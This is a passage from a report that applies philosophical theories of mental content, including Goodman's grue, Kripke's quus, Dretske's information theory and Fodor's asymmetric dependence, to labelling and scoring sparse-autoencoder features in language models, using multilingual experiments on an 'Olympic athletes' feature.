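Karne suggests that a more general feature may fire when a specific one does not, possibly because the model is less confident about rare kinds of text. A feature for athletes in general might fire on the Serbian sentence instead of one for Olympic athletes. Someone who describes Krezel as "an athlete" has not denied that he is an Olympic athlete, and it would be odd to interpret the specific feature's failure to fire as a denial.

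For an ordinary feature, the case against treating inactivity as representing something seems stronger. That would change if later layers used the inactivity as a signal, but inactivity alone doesn't show that they do. On this view, if a feature that represents Olympic athletes doesn't activate when one is named in Serbian Cyrillic, it has failed to represent the athlete but hasn't misrepresented anything, like the person who overlooks the distant horse.

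The omission can still mislead people. An auditor who monitors a deception feature may take its inactivity to mean that a text contains no deception. This gives the inactivity a derived meaning, like the one drivers give an unlit fuel light, and that meaning can be false. The miss rate therefore matters greatly for auditing, whether or not the misses are errors by the model.

### Grue, quus and natural contents

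We can't dismiss "Olympic athletes, in English or Russian" as artificial simply because it contains an "or", since "Olympic athletes" is equivalent to a disjunction too. A text is about Olympic athletes if and only if it is about them in English, or in Russian, or in Serbian Latin, or in Serbian Cyrillic, and so on through every rendering. Which content is simpler depends on the terms we start with. If we start with contents that are specific to a rendering, "Olympic athletes" is a very long disjunction and the restricted content is a short one. If we start with topics and languages as separate terms, "Olympic athletes" is a single term and the restricted content requires three.

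Nelson Goodman made the same point about colours in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Something is "grue" if we examine it before a certain future time and it is green, or if we do not examine it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but if all emeralds are green, those we first examine after that time will be green, and if all emeralds are grue, they will be blue. Goodman also defined "bleen", with blue and green exchanged. We might reject "grue" as artificial because its definition combines two colours with a time, but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could reject "green" for the same reason. They would define "green" as grue if examined before that time, and bleen otherwise.

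Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched, because people have used it in many successful predictions. "Olympic athletes" is likewise a familiar expression, while hardly anyone has needed a term for "Olympic athletes except in Serbian Cyrillic". But entrenchment is a fact about human language. If we used it to settle a feature's content, we would be assuming that the model divides texts as we do, which is what we are trying to find out.

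Saul Kripke's example in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) is closer to the case of missing causes. Suppose a person has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. "Quus" is a rule that gives the same answers as "plus" for these numbers, and 5 for all others. The person is then asked for 68 plus 57 and answers 125. A sceptic asks what shows that the person meant "plus" all along, since every earlier answer fits "quus" equally well.

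Kripke gives two objections to the reply that the person was always disposed to answer 125, and they match the two forms of the disjunction problem. First, people are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit, and these dispositions do not make the wrong answers right. Second, some numbers are so long that a person would die before hearing the whole question. If dispositions determined meaning, nobody would mean addition, because nobody can add such numbers. Similarly, feature 4327's inactivity on Serbian Cyrillic may be a limit on its performance and not on its content, though Kripke's sceptic would reply that nothing about the feature makes this true.

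David Lewis offered an answer in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). Some properties are more natural than others, meaning that things that share them really resemble one another and have similar causal powers. When two interpretations fit a person's behaviour equally well, the correct one assigns the more natural contents. Lewis therefore preferred addition to the rule for "quus", and similar reasoning favours "green" over "grue".

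Lewis took the most natural properties to be those of fundamental physics, which are of little direct help here. Fodor argued in 1974 that the categories of sciences such as psychology are "wildly disjunctive" from the perspective of physics, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* explains. "Olympic athletes" is surely such a category. Adding an exception for Serbian Cyrillic makes the definition even longer, so by this measure the concept without the exception is more natural. But it is not obvious that definitions for a system trained only on text should start from physics.

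Another option is to start from tokens, since these are the model's inputs. This favors the restricted content, because it covers fewer token sequences, and the Latin and Cyrillic spellings of a Serbian word consist of different tokens. Language and script are also among the most useful divisions of text for predicting the next token, since a sentence that begins in Serbian Cyrillic will almost always continue in it. For a model that makes such predictions, "text in English" may be as natural a category as any topic.

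A third option is to start from the directions the model itself uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* assumes that a network has a set of unknown true features and that a dictionary should approximate them. If researchers could identify these features, they would be good candidates for the basic terms. Karne's finding that English sentences share many more features with their Russian paraphrases than with unrelated sentences suggests that some of the model's directions follow content across languages. But dictionaries don't reliably identify the whole set. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares nine autoencoders trained from different random starting points and counts the features that appear in only one of them. A content that corresponds to one entry in one dictionary might require several in another.

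We also cannot find the natural content just by looking at what the feature's strongest examples have in common. Boghossian adopts an account of natural kinds from Kripke and Hilary Putnam, on which "gold" refers to the kind of substance that most of the original samples belong to, even if some were iron pyrites. A labelling model works from texts that are mostly in English. If most of the texts for feature 4327 are about Olympic athletes, then most share both a topic and a language, and we cannot tell from the samples which of these matters.

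Naturalness therefore helps with some restrictions more than others. Feature 4327 missed only the Serbian Cyrillic version, so the restriction has to make an exception for one combination of language and alphabet, which resembles the arbitrary cut-off in "quus". "Olympic athletes, in renderings that were common in training" is less arbitrary. But how common a rendering was in training may only explain why the feature works better on some texts, just as daylight explains why people recognize horses better at noon without being part of what they recognize.

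If a feature represents nothing when it doesn't fire, then feature 4327's failure to fire on Serbian Cyrillic text is not an error, even if its content is "Olympic athletes". That content and "Olympic athletes, except in Serbian Cyrillic" then fit its observed firings equally well, and naturalness favours the first. Naturalness would favour "Olympic athletes" much less for a feature that fired only in English, because the distinction between English and other languages is important for predicting text.

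## Information theories of content and the scores given to labels

It is hard to check which of two contents is more natural. Informational theories rely instead on probabilities, which we can estimate by counting. Interpretability researchers count in much the same way when they score a label, so many objections to these theories also apply to treating the best-scoring label as a feature's content.

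### Dretske's condition and its successors

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske defined the information that a signal carries. If B means that the signal occurs, then it carries the information that X, under given background conditions, if

Pr(X | B) = 1 and Pr(X) < 1

A signal carries the information that X only if it makes X certain and X was not certain already. So a feature's firing carries the information that a text is about an Olympic athlete only if the feature never fires on a text that isn't about one. Firing on a single article about a chess champion could violate this condition.

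Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, give two reasons why this approach lost support. In nature, one state hardly ever makes another certain. And if a state can represent only what its occurrence guarantees, it can never be wrong. Dretske tried to allow for error by requiring this guarantee only during a learning period.

Later theories compare probabilities without requiring certainty. Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory (1999) covers only terms for natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances. It holds that a mental term refers to the kind whose members activate it in the highest proportion of encounters. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, kind K1 activates a term in 4 of 6 encounters, K2 in 3 of 3, and K3 in 1 of 4. The term refers to K2, even though K1 activates it more often in total.

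Marius Usher, in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), makes two comparisons. As Artiga and Sebastián summarize the theory, a state B represents X if

Pr(B | X) > Pr(B | Y) for every other candidate content Y, and

Pr(X | B) > Pr(X | B′) for every other state B′

Suppose a brain has one state that responds to dogs and another that responds to mammals in general. Dogs might activate the mammal state more reliably than any other animal does. But a dog is more likely to be present when the dog state is active than when the mammal state is, so the second inequality prevents the mammal state from representing dogs. Chris Eliasmith similarly holds that a neural state represents the set of causes with the highest statistical dependence on it across all stimulus conditions.

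These theories allow for some mistakes, because a fox can occasionally activate a state that dogs activate more reliably. Artiga and Sebastián argue that the theories still rule out other mistakes. Droneflies are harmless insects that look like honeybees, and predators avoid both. As droneflies multiply, the resemblance protects bees less, so bees could evolve away from the appearance that predators avoid. Droneflies would then activate the predator's state more reliably than bees do, and on these theories the state could no longer represent bees. But if it represented droneflies, we could not explain why the predator refuses to eat them.

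### Precision and recall as theories of content

Two probabilities are especially common in scoring labels:

Precision = Pr(concept present | feature fires)

Recall = Pr(feature fires | concept present)

For the imaginary feature in the previous section, the label "Olympic athletes" has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.75. Recall is one minus the miss rate.

Precision depends partly on how common the concept is, so it does not equal one minus the false-alarm rate. Suppose that 1,000 of a million texts are about Olympic athletes. A feature with a recall of 0.75 fires on 750 of them. If it also fires on 0.1 percent of the other texts, those 999 false alarms bring its precision down to 0.43. The same feature would have much higher precision in a collection of sports news.

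To compare labels, a researcher needs a collection of texts, a judgement of which texts fit each label, and a record of when the feature fired. Roche and Sober call a causal theory of content purely probabilistic if it uses only this kind of information, namely a list of possible causes and their joint probabilities with the vehicle's activity. A researcher who concludes that a feature represents whatever its best-scoring label describes is therefore applying a purely probabilistic theory, and the choice of score determines which one. For instance, choosing the label with the highest recall applies Rupert's rule without the restriction to natural kinds.

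*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) does not draw this conclusion. It defines the goal of a label as a human-readable approximation of which inputs activate a unit and which do not. A score can measure how well a label meets that goal without establishing what the unit represents. We need a theory of content only when we treat some of the unit's responses as errors.

### How researchers score labels

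In an early large test of automatic labels, before sparse autoencoders became common, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They scored each label by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from the label alone, then calculating how well the predictions correlated with the real activations.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 labels that had scored at least 0.8. To find misses, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences. To find false alarms, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had the language model judge whether it fit the label. By the definitions above, the labels had an average recall of 0.64 and precision of 0.50. Huang and colleagues swap these two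 terms because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's firing. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

The original scores were high partly because each used only ten text excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the five random excerpts have about a 0.5 percent chance of including one. The label would almost certainly receive a perfect score even though the neuron responds to only one of the two years in the label.

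Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 ways of scoring labels. They illustrate the problem with a neuron that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Precision and recall in the table are defined as above. The last column gives the Jaccard index, as used in the Serbian experiments, between the set of pictures that fit the label and the set that activate the neuron.

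| Label | Precision | Recall | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision does not distinguish the label "pet" from a broader one such as "animal", nor does recall distinguish it from narrower ones such as "dog" or "cat". Perhaps the most common way to check a label is to show people the inputs that most activate a unit and ask whether the label fits them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only what this report calls precision, so a label that is far too broad can pass.

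They then tested whether each score falls when a correct concept is replaced by one that is too narrow or too broad. Only five scores passed, including the Jaccard index, Pearson's correlation and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Correlation failed when the sample consisted of the strongest activations plus random examples, as in the original GPT-4 scores. But the test for concepts that are too narrow removes half of the concept's cases at random. Removing every Serbian Cyrillic text from a large web collection would affect far fewer cases, so a score can pass this test and still be nearly the same for "Olympic athletes" and "Olympic athletes, except in Serbian Cyrillic".

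*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) uses a measure that resembles recall but does not depend on a label. The researchers sampled 2 million tokens of text and, for each feature, collected 15 short excerpts on which it fired. A language model then wrote similar texts, and the feature's sensitivity was the fraction of these on which it fired. Some features with a clear common theme had only moderate or low sensitivity. In preliminary experiments, also giving the language model the feature's label made its texts less likely to activate the feature, which suggests that the labels were misleading. The new texts still depend on the original excerpts, so if all 15 are in English, the new texts will probably be in English too.

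*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method that can give a feature several descriptions and separately scores how varied they are and how well they fit. This is more informative than forcing one phrase to cover unrelated topics. But if the method described feature 4327 as responding to "Olympic athletes" and "chess champions", we still wouldn't know whether chess champions are part of the feature's content or activate it by mistake. Artiga and Sebastián make the same objection to an amendment of Rupert's theory. The amendment gives a state a disjunctive content if two kinds activate it about equally often. A predator that constantly mistakes droneflies for bees would satisfy this condition, even though its responses to droneflies are mistakes.

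According to Karne, earlier evaluations of labels were also monolingual. They checked how well a label fits the kinds of input it was written from, but did not test it on translations or transliterations of that input.

### Wide labels, narrow labels and rare renderings

Broadening a label cannot reduce its precision. Every text about an Olympic athlete is also about an athlete, so any firing that is correct under the label "Olympic athlete" is also correct under "athlete". A label as broad as "text" has perfect precision for every feature.

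Recall can increase when we narrow a label. Let C be a concept, such as "Olympic athletes", and let r stand for the renderings in which it can occur. The recall for C is a weighted average of the recall in each rendering:

Pr(fires | C) = Σᵣ Pr(r | C) × Pr(fires | C in r)

The recall for C is an average across its renderings, so it can't be higher than the recall in the rendering the feature handles best. If that rendering is English, "C in English" has at least as high a recall as "C", so recall favours the label "C in English" even though precision favours "C".

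The miss rates from layer 53 in the Serbian experiments show how large these effects could be. The table covers 100,000 texts that contain the concept, and a feature with the average miss rate for each rendering. If the concept is equally common in English, Russian, Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic, each contributes texts in proportion to its estimated share of the web, which is 45, 6.5, 0.175 and 0.075 percent respectively.

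| Rendering | Texts with the concept | Recall | Texts on which the feature fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86,957 | 92.7% | 80,609 |
| Russian | 12,560 | 84.6% | 10,626 |
| Serbian Latin | 338 | 74.4% | 252 |
| Serbian Cyrillic | 145 | 65.4% | 95 |

Overall recall is about 91.6 percent. If the feature missed every Serbian Cyrillic text, recall would still be about 91.5 percent. A test with 1,000 texts that contain the concept would include only one or two in Serbian Cyrillic, so in practice a score on ordinary web text cannot reveal the failure.

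These figures are only an illustration, since the miss rates are averages over many features that Karne selected for firing on English and Russian. But they show how much depends on the choice of texts. If we gave the four renderings equal weight, recall would be 79.3 percent, and missing every Cyrillic text would reduce it to 62.9 percent. The feature is the same in both calculations. Eliasmith's phrase "all stimulus conditions" doesn't specify how much weight each condition should get, and Roche and Sober require objective probabilities without choosing an interpretation of them.

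Combining precision and recall does produce a choice between "C" and narrower labels. In terms of counts, the F1 score is

F1 = 2 × hits / (texts on which the feature fires + texts that fit the label)

Extending a label to another rendering raises the F1 score only if the feature's recall in that rendering is more than half the current score. If the feature in the table has no false alarms, its F1 score for "C" is about 0.956, so the cut-off is about 48 percent. The feature's recall in Serbian Cyrillic is 65.4 percent, so "C" scores slightly higher than "C, except in Serbian Cyrillic".

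But the cut-off comes from the formula, which gives precision and recall equal importance. Under the F2 score, a common variant that treats recall as twice as important, the cut-off rises to about 75 percent, and "C, except in Serbian Cyrillic" scores slightly higher than "C". Enough weight on recall would favour "C in English". An auditor who cares more about avoiding misses might have good reason to use F2, but those priorities can't change what the feature represents.

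### Athletes, texts and tokens

Scores also depend on which candidates we compare. When a person sees a dog, the dog causes a pattern of activity in the retina, which causes a belief. The belief is about the dog, even though the retinal pattern is a more immediate cause. The distality problem is to explain why a state represents one link in its causal chain and not an earlier or later one. It differs from the disjunction problem, where the competing causes, such as a dog and a fox, are alternatives.

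Artiga and Sebastián give the example of the fusiform face area, a brain region that researchers usually take to represent faces. Its activity probably has a stronger statistical connection with activity in earlier parts of the visual system, which pass on the information about faces, than with faces themselves. A theory that selects the strongest connection would imply that the region represents that earlier activity rather than faces.

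Feature 4327 has a similar causal chain. A skier competes, a journalist writes about the race, software divides the report into tokens, and the first 39 layers of the model process them before the feature fires at layer 40. The feature might represent the athlete, the fact that the text is about an athlete, a pattern of tokens, or the activity of an earlier layer. The tokens alone determine the feature's activation, whatever happened in the race.

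Labels are often ambiguous. For example, "Olympic athletes" could describe the people or the texts that mention them. Label scoring cannot separate the two because it uses judgements about texts. It also rarely tests a label such as "one of the following 400,000 token sequences", which might fit the feature's behaviour much better than any topic.

The choice of link affects how we interpret the Serbian results. The two Serbian versions of a sentence about an athlete have the same meaning but share no tokens. If the feature represents certain patterns of tokens, we have no reason to expect it to fire on both versions. If it represents athletes or texts about athletes, we need another explanation for the missing response, such as a lack of training on Cyrillic.

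Eliasmith proposed excluding causes that are connected to the state by a computation inside the system. This would prevent feature 4327 from representing the activity of layer 39. Artiga and Sebastián object that some brain states do represent other states of the brain or body, which the proposal would rule out. It also fails to exclude light and the appearance of a face, which are outside the brain but closer to the brain state in the causal chain than the face is. The token sequence a model receives seems to be a similar case.

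### Roche and Sober's result

A satisfactory theory has to solve both the disjunction problem and the distality problem, a combined task that Roche and Sober call "the hard problem". They set a very low standard for each part, since a theory only has to select the right content for at least one set of probabilities. In the disjunction problem, the candidate contents are X, Y and "X or Y", and the theory has to select X alone. X and Y cannot both be true, and the vehicle is sometimes active when X is true and sometimes when Y is true. In the distality problem, the candidates are three links in a causal chain, and the theory has to select the middle one.

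They examined eight basic theories. The third column of the table translates each condition into the terms used for scoring labels.

| Theory | Condition for the content X | As a rule for labels | Disjunction problem | Distality problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Pr(X given B) = 1 | Perfect precision | Fails | Fails |
| T2 | Pr(B given X) = 1 | Perfect recall | Passes | Fails |
| T3 | Pr(X given B) > Pr(X) | Firing makes the concept more likely | Passes | Fails |
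| T4 | Pr(B given X) > Pr(B) | The concept makes firing more likely | Passes | Fails |
| T5 | Highest Pr(X given B) | Highest precision | Fails | Passes |
| T6 | Highest Pr(B given X) | Highest recall | Passes | Fails |
| T7 | Highest Pr(X given B) − Pr(X) | Largest gain in precision over the concept's base rate | Passes | Fails |
| T8 | Highest Pr(B given X) − Pr(B) | Largest gain in recall over the overall firing rate | Passes | Fails |

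T3 and T4 are mathematically equivalent, so Roche and Sober count them as one theory. T8 ranks candidates in the same order as T6 because it subtracts the same number from each candidate's score. None of the theories passes both tests.

T5 fails the disjunction problem because broadening a content never lowers its precision, and here always raises it. T6 passes because "Olympic athletes" can have a higher recall than "Olympic athletes or chess champions". But for missing causes, favoring a disjunct over the disjunction can give the wrong answer. "Olympic athletes" is itself the disjunction of "Olympic athletes in English" and "Olympic athletes in any other rendering", and with recall figures like those from layer 53, T6 selects "Olympic athletes in English". A theory can therefore pass Roche and Sober's test by selecting a content that is too narrow.

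The proof that T6 fails the distality problem is short. Let X mean that a dog is present, R that a certain retinal pattern occurs, and B that the belief occurs. Roche and Sober assume that the dog affects the belief only through the retinal pattern. Once we know whether R occurred, knowing whether a dog was present does not change the probability of B. It follows that

Pr(B | X) = Pr(R | X) × Pr(B | R) + Pr(not R | X) × Pr(B | not R)

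Pr(B | X) is a weighted average of Pr(B | R) and Pr(B | not R). Pr(B | R) is the larger of the two because the retinal pattern makes the belief more likely. Pr(B | X) is therefore lower than Pr(B | R) unless dogs always produce the pattern, in which case they are equal, so T6 can never select the dog. In one of Roche and Sober's examples, Pr(R | X) is 0.598, Pr(B | R) is 0.993 and Pr(B | not R) is 0.103. Pr(B | X) is then about 0.64, and the retinal pattern has a much higher recall than the dog.

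T5 handles the distality problem because precision also depends on how common each cause is. In the same example, the probability of X given the belief is 0.676, compared with 0.632 for R and 0.637 for a more distant cause. X can be more probable than R when dogs produce several retinal patterns, each of which accounts for only some of the beliefs. However, the disjunction of all these patterns might be more probable than the dog. Similarly, any single token sequence accounts for few of a feature's firings, but the set of all sequences that make it fire accounts for all of them.

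Roche and Sober also tested 240 hybrids. Half require a content to satisfy several of the conditions in the table, and half require it to satisfy at least one of several. None passes both tests. Requiring both the highest precision and the highest recall, for example, fails both tests, because the precision condition always excludes the right answer in the disjunction problem and the recall condition always does so in the distality problem. Requiring at least one of the two allows a wrong answer. Selecting the content with the highest Pearson correlation also fails the distality problem, although correlation was one of the five scores that passed the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues.

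One unusual measure does pass both tests. It selects the content with the highest value of

Pr(X | B)² − Pr(X)²

Roche and Sober do not defend this measure as a theory of content, and they see no reason to square the probabilities instead of, say, cubing them. The measure also fails a stricter disjunction test, in which X and Y each make the vehicle more likely to be active. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 texts are about Olympic athletes and another 100 are about chess champions, and that a feature fires on 90 of the first group, 20 of the second and no others. The measure is about 0.66 for "Olympic athletes" and 0.96 for "Olympic athletes or chess champions", so it selects the disjunction.

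Roche and Sober did not examine every probabilistic theory, and notably left out the F1 score. In the example just given, F1 is 0.86 for "Olympic athletes", 0.71 for the disjunction and 0.19 for "chess champions", so it passes the stricter test. It can also pass the distality test. For example, a vehicle might be active about half the time and depend only slightly on any of its causes. If the middle cause is present 90 percent of the time, the more distant one 50 percent and the closest one 1 percent, their F1 scores can be about 0.63, 0.50 and 0.02.

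That case is very artificial, though, and passing such weak tests is only what Roche and Sober call "a minor victory". For an actual feature, the set of all token sequences on which it fires has a perfect F1 score. "Olympic athletes" can score higher than every alternative only if we exclude that set, and nothing in the definition of F1 justifies excluding it.

Their result also does not apply to theories that use information besides probabilities. Two features could fire on the same texts even though training shaped them differently or the model uses them differently. A purely probabilistic theory must give both features the same content, but a theory that also uses their history or effects need not. Artiga and Sebastián add that statistical dependence is everywhere, so it cannot explain why only some states are representations. They suggest that a state's function might explain this, and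 also how the state can represent a distant cause despite correlating more strongly with a closer one.

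## Fodor's asymmetric dependence applied to a feature

A record of which texts activate a feature does not show why they do. Two features could have the same precision and recall even if one responds to Serbian only because it responds to English and the other responds to each language independently. Fodor's theory of content, which he proposed in 1987 and revised in 1990, relies on this kind of difference.

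### Laws that depend on other laws

The theory concerns laws, such as "dogs cause this state", and not single events. In the formulation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a vehicle B represents Xs if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that Xs cause B.
2. If things that are not Xs also cause B, they do so only because Xs do, and not the other way round.
3. The dependence in condition 2 holds at a single time.

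Suppose dogs cause a certain state in a person's brain, and foxes sometimes cause it in bad light. If dogs stopped causing the state, foxes would stop too, because a fox causes it only when the person takes the fox for a dog. But if the person learned to recognize foxes, foxes would stop causing the state and dogs would still cause it. The dependence is therefore asymmetric, because the connection between foxes and the state depends on the connection between dogs and the state, but not the reverse. On Fodor's theory, the state therefore represents dogs, and when a fox causes it, it misrepresents the fox as a dog.

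The theory excludes the content "dogs or foxes" in the same way. Without the law that dogs cause the state, neither animal would cause it, but that law could hold without the law that "dogs or foxes" cause it. The theory also allows things other than dogs to cause the state without any mistake. For example, the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" can make someone think of dogs, but only because dogs themselves can do so.

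Condition 3 excludes dependence that existed only in the past. Pavlov's dogs salivated at the sound of a bell because food had made them salivate earlier, yet salivation does not represent food. Similarly, a feature may have responded to English early in training and to Serbian only later. That order does not make its present response to Serbian depend on its response to English.

The law in condition 1 can have exceptions. Trees add a ring every year, although a tree may add none in a very bad season. "Texts about Olympic athletes activate feature 4327" can likewise be a law even if some of those texts don't activate it. If an article about a chess champion also activates the feature, then under Fodor's theory we need to find out whether it would still do so if texts about Olympic athletes did not.

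### Three possible wirings

For the Serbian results, the important question is how different renderings reach the feature. We can compare three simple patterns of connection, or wirings.

Suppose that the model produces the same pattern of activity for every rendering of text about Olympic athletes, and that this pattern activates feature 4327. If we cut the connection from the pattern to the feature, no rendering activates the feature. If we cut only the connection from Serbian Cyrillic to the pattern, the other renderings still activate the feature. The law for each rendering therefore depends on the general law about Olympic athletes, which doesn't depend on any single rendering. The feature's content is "Olympic athletes", and the feature is correct when it fires on a Serbian sentence about an Olympic athlete.

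This verdict is credible, but it depends on considering only kinds of text as candidates for the content. If the shared stage is also a candidate, the theory implies that the content is the stage. Texts activate the feature only because the stage does, and the stage could still activate the feature if we cut its connections to all texts. This is the distality problem again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it for a dog that a person recognizes through a single visual pattern, where the theory implies that the content is the pattern. Fodor gave two reasons why his theory avoids the problem, but Adams and Aizawa (1997) challenge both in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*. The rest of this section considers only kinds of text as candidates.

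Now suppose each rendering has a separate route to the feature. If we cut the English route, Russian and Serbian texts still activate the feature, and the same holds for every other route. Cutting every route except the Russian one would break the general law, but Russian texts would still activate the feature. So there is no fundamental law on which all the others depend. People also have separate routes, since they can recognize a dog by its appearance or its bark, and critics have used this as an objection to Fodor's theory.

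Fodor's conditions are meant to be sufficient for content, not necessary, so a feature that fails them might still have content, but the theory doesn't specify what that content is. This is disappointing because someone who recognizes dogs by sight and by sound seems to have a single concept of dogs. A defender could reply that the feature represents the disjunction of all renderings that have a route to it. If every rendering has one, this disjunction is equivalent to "Olympic athletes". If Serbian Cyrillic has none, the content is "Olympic athletes, except in Serbian Cyrillic".

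Finally, suppose that Serbian text activates the feature only after the model converts it into some internal English version. If English stopped activating the feature, Serbian would stop too, but if the conversion failed, English text would still activate it. Serbian then depends asymmetrically on English, just as foxes depend on dogs. The feature's content would be "Olympic athletes, in English", and every firing on Serbian text would be an error.

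That is hard to believe. A person who learns Serbian as an adult may understand it at first by silently translating it into English. If she reads about a Serbian swimmer at the Olympics and thinks of an Olympic athlete, her thought is correct, even though it depends on her English.

The argument that rules out "dogs or foxes" also rules out "Olympic athletes, in any language" if the feature responds to Serbian text only because it responds to English text. A defender could reply that condition 2 applies only to things that are not Xs, so if X is "Olympic athletes", it doesn't apply to a Serbian text about an Olympic athlete. But the same reply would allow "dogs or foxes", because that content includes foxes.

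### What the theory implies about misses

Fodor built his theory to deal with extra causes. Its three conditions all concern things that cause the vehicle, and none covers an X that fails to cause it. The theory therefore doesn't directly address feature 4327's failure to activate on the Serbian Cyrillic sentence about Maciej Krezel.

Fodor's theory weakens one argument for giving the feature a narrower content. Condition 1 requires a law, and a law can hold despite many exceptions. For example, mosquito bites cause malaria, even though most bites don't transmit it. So a miss rate of about a quarter for Serbian Cyrillic is compatible with a law about Olympic athletes in general. But the theory doesn't specify how many exceptions are too many, which matters for a feature that misses more than half of cases.

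The reason for a miss also matters under the theory. If there is a shared stage, Serbian Cyrillic might be only weakly connected to it. Feature 4327 would then miss some Cyrillic sentences, but the pattern of dependence would be the same and the content would still be "Olympic athletes". The weak connection could arise early in the model. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found that their models' tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, which the first layers had to reassemble before they could process the meaning. The same may be true of Serbian Cyrillic, which takes the most tokens.

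If a feature never fires on Serbian Cyrillic, the theory does not determine whether it represents "Olympic athletes" or "Olympic athletes, except in Serbian Cyrillic". The laws connecting each of these contents to the feature depend on the same texts, so anything that breaks one law breaks the other, and the dependence is symmetric.

### Breaking a law by disabling a route

Philosophers have mostly had to imagine what would happen if dogs stopped causing thoughts about dogs. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* argues that Fodor must consider whether the laws depend on one another in actual cases, not only in hypothetical cases where his conditions hold. In a language model, researchers can test for this dependence by experiment.

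Researchers would first collect texts about Olympic athletes in each rendering, together with unrelated texts, and record the feature's score on all of them. They would then look for activity in earlier layers through which one rendering affects the feature, and replace it with the average activity for unrelated texts in the same rendering. They would run the rest of the model as usual and measure which renderings still activated the feature. The model's weights stay fixed, so the experiment tests dependence at a single time, as condition 3 requires. Training a new model without English would instead provide evidence about the feature's history.

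The table shows which renderings would still activate the feature under each wiring. Serbian counts as one rendering, and the last column is based on the assumption that Russian has its own route.

| Connection disabled | Shared stage | Separate routes | Serbian through English |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step of the Serbian route | English, Russian | English, Russian | English, Russian |
| First step of the English route | Russian, Serbian | Russian, Serbian | Russian, Serbian |
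| Last step of the English route | None | Russian, Serbian | Russian |

The last row distinguishes all three wirings, but the last column reveals a problem for Fodor's theory. If we disable the last step of the English route, from the internal English version to the feature, Serbian texts also stop activating the feature. If we disable the first step, from English tokens to that internal version, English texts stop activating the feature but Serbian texts still do. Disabling either step breaks the law that English texts activate the feature, but Serbian depends on that law only when we disable the last step.

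The example of dogs and foxes has the same problem. We assumed that foxes would stop causing the state if dogs did, but that depends on why dogs stopped. If they stopped because their appearance changed, a fox that resembled the old kind of dog could still cause the state. An experiment can show how a model's parts are connected, but it can't determine which way of breaking the link between dogs and the state should count under Fodor's theory.

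If Russian also passed through English, the columns for a shared stage and for English would be identical. Researchers would then have to find out whether the stage tracks English words or concepts. They could test this with ambiguous words such as "seal", which in English means both an animal and a stamp, while Serbian has two unrelated words, *foka* and *pečat*. A feature for the animal should sometimes respond to Serbian texts about stamps if Serbian passes through English words, but only rarely if it passes through concepts.

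Disabling a route also requires care. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which examines the removal of language information from models, emphasizes that an intervention should remove its target without distorting everything else. If a feature stops activating after widespread damage, we learn little about dependence. Researchers can check for such damage by removing the same amount of activity at random and by measuring whether unrelated features still work.

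Switching off the features whose labels mention the language may not disable a route, as Qian and Scherrer (2026) show in *Language Defaults Before Content*. In Gemma 3 4B, a smaller relative of the model with feature 4327, replacing the full activation vector at one token made 76 to 97 percent of outputs switch to English. When they instead removed and added features associated with the two languages, the share of outputs in English stayed at its usual 0 to 5 percent. So if switching off an "English" feature had no effect on feature 4327, English might still affect it through activity that the language features don't capture.

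### Whether models process other languages through English

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, studied this question in Llama-2, a family of models whose training text was about 90 percent English. They used the logit lens, a method that applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which token that layer favours. When the model translated the French word *fleur* into Chinese, the middle layers favoured the English "flower", and only layers near the end favoured the Chinese word.

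Wendler and colleagues suggested that Llama-2 works with concepts, and that these concepts are closer to English words than to words in other languages because English dominated the training. If they are right, the model has a stage that is shared across languages but biased towards English. They did not conclude that the model first translates into English. The logit lens could not detect most of the activity in the middle layers, because that activity had little bearing on the choice of the next token.

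In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) drew the stronger conclusion that four later models make key decisions in a space closest to English. While each model wrote in another language, the researchers checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in earlier layers. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71 percent of words in Gemma-2-27b and 41 percent in Aya-23-35B, a model trained on 23 languages. Nouns and verbs generally showed the effect more than grammatical words. The researchers also added directions to the models' activity to make them write about a given topic, and directions computed from English text worked better than those computed from text in the language the model was writing.

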